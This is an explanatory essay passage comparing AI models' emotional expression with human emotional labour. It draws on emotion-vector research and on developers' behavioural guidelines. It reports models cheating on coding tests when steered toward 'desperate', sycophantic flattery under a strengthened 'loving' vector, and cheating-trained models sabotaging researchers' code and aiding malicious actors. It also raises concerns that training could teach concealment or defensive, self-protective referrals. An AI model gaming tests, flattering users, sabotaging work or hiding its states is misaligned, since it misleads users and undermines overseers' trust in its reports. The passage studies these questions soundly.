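The "loving" vector's activity came before the display, as the feeling does in deep acting. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply. One user complained that the last answer had been useless, and another had just learned that honey never spoils. In all eight cases, the vector was more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Across emotions, activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

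This doesn't prove anything like deep acting. A pattern that helps a model choose warm words will be active just before them, as it might be in a novelist about to write a kind character's lines. And a rise in "loving" before a reply about honey looks more like a general habit of style than a response to someone's trouble.

The training that turned the model into an assistant also seems to have changed its general tone. It made emotion vectors such as "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, and the changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions (a correlation of 0.90). Such a uniform shift makes formulaic replies more likely. However, the emotion vectors themselves probably come mostly from the human writing the model learned from first.

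One of the steering experiments produced something like the mismatch in surface acting, where a call-center agent can sound calm while anger affects what he does for the caller. The researchers gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away from the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly toward that vector. Yet in a transcript they examined closely, the steered model cheated without any visible sign of desperation.

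The experiment shows that such a mismatch is possible, not that it is common, because the researchers strengthened the vector themselves. They also found a pattern for characters who hide an emotion, for example by staying calm when they would normally show anger. A model can evidently represent surface acting, which is different from doing it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign in the model of the lasting state that makes surface acting so tiring for people. The emotion vectors mostly followed whatever emotion mattered for the next few words. However, a model could still retrieve emotions from earlier in the conversation when they are relevant, and the researchers' methods may have missed a lasting state.

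Even if models had a counterpart to deep acting, more of it would not necessarily help users. In one test, strengthening the "loving" vector made the model agree more with the user without paying closer attention to them. The test message came from someone who believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Normally the model explained politely that people remember coincidences and forget misses. With the vector strengthened, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint scenes of joy. When the vector was weakened, the model disagreed more bluntly.

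Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy. They did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Google's accidental penalty on reasoning, which concerned shortcuts rather than emotions.

### What a rule about referrals might teach

An agent can follow a rule and still regard it as the company's, like the one at Thistle who blamed the system for the security check. Anthropic suspects that a model may not see a rule as separate from itself in this way.

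Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If training enforces this rule even in unusual cases where a referral isn't in the person's interest, the model might come to behave like someone who cares more about covering themselves than about the person they are talking to. It might do so in other conversations as well. A crisis counselor who makes defensive referrals has the same fault, but it needn't affect how he treats his friends.

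The argument depends on three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that training on a narrow behavior can have broad effects. In a study by MacDiarmid and others that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage work, including the researchers' own code. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a grader's supposed preference changed a harmless choice of coding style in two models that others had trained to cheat on tasks. The effect was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. Narrow training clearly can affect other behavior, but how much depends on the model.

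The second claim is that what spreads depends on what the behavior seems to imply about the one doing it. Some support comes from inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the cheating is allowed. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider misbehavior. The model still cheats and earns the same reward, but it no longer violates anyone's instructions. This is a little like telling a call center agent that a stiff sentence is in the script only for the lawyers.

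The third claim, that a referral rule in particular would teach self-protection, is the least certain. Unlike cheating, which is plainly wrong, recommending a therapist is often good advice. A model trained on the rule might become cautious instead, or only learn to mention therapists a lot.

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model. The first would always refer people to therapists, the second would refer them only when it helped, and the third would always refer them after an explanation that the law required it. Researchers would then test the copies on unrelated matters, such as whether they admit mistakes or give vague answers about taxes. If Anthropic is right, the first copy should do worst. If the rule only creates a habit, the first copy should differ from the second mainly in how often it mentions therapists.

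Either way, the rule makes one formula more likely, since people who don't need a referral get one too. That may be justified where a missing referral could lead to a death and an unnecessary one is only annoying. The same trade-off applies to the compulsory question on the 988 line. Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it uses a few absolute ones for especially dangerous behavior.

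A referral can come from a product feature instead of the model. In a post on protecting its users' well-being, Anthropic says it has added features that identify when someone may need professional support and direct them to it. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of splitting a job between two workers. If a separate feature reliably offers the phone number, the developer has less reason to train the model to put one in every reply.

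### From style rules to judgment

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently emphasized judgment more in their public guidance. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of principles toward teaching the model why it should act in certain ways.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI described an earlier version as having one section on the model's default conversational style, "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and another on formatting and delivery. The October 2026 revision retired much of the detailed style guidance and was organized around five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of them is care, which means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and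 doing work that people can rely on. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

This should make formulaic replies somewhat less likely. "That must be so hard" is an easy way to sound empathetic, but it shows little attention to the person's circumstances. Attending to the circumstances of the woman who had stopped opening letters from the court would mean telling her about the deadline.

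But the change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in hard cases. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

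Someone also has to turn the values into scores. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning to reward appropriate replies on sensitive topics. People's preferences between replies, and data based on the company's own thinking about Claude's character, determine what counts as appropriate. Thistle's scorecard also started from values and became a list of things for the coach to listen for. A grader that has to judge "care" could easily end up looking for the same few signs. The companies' public guidance describes how they want models to behave, but an outsider would need to see what the graders check to know whether judgment has replaced formula in the training.

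### One habit for every user

Agents differ, which limits how many people any one habit affects. A Thistle caller might get an agent who used her name seven times or one who never used it, and if she called back, she would probably get a different agent.

A single released model may answer millions of people. In a hypothetical example, an agent who takes 30 calls a day and says "I completely understand" in half of them says it to 15 callers, while a model with the same habit and ten million conversations a day says it in five million. The model's replies will vary somewhat with chance, users' requests and the instructions of companies that build on it. But switching chatbots may not help much, because Gueorguieva and colleagues found much the same template in models from three developers.

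This makes formulaic responses more widespread, but also easier to study and correct. Researchers can send a model the same message a thousand times, or train two copies that differ in only one respect, as Højmark and colleagues did, whereas no supervisor can have an agent take the same call twice with no memory of the first. Thistle had to send its agents on a Saturday course to change how they expressed empathy, while a developer can change one model and give the new version to everyone.

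A bad correction spreads as fast as a good one. In an experiment, Zhan and colleagues' bonus for using many tactics in each reply backfired and produced overstuffed replies. If an update to a popular chatbot had included the same bonus, every user could have been getting such replies by the next morning.
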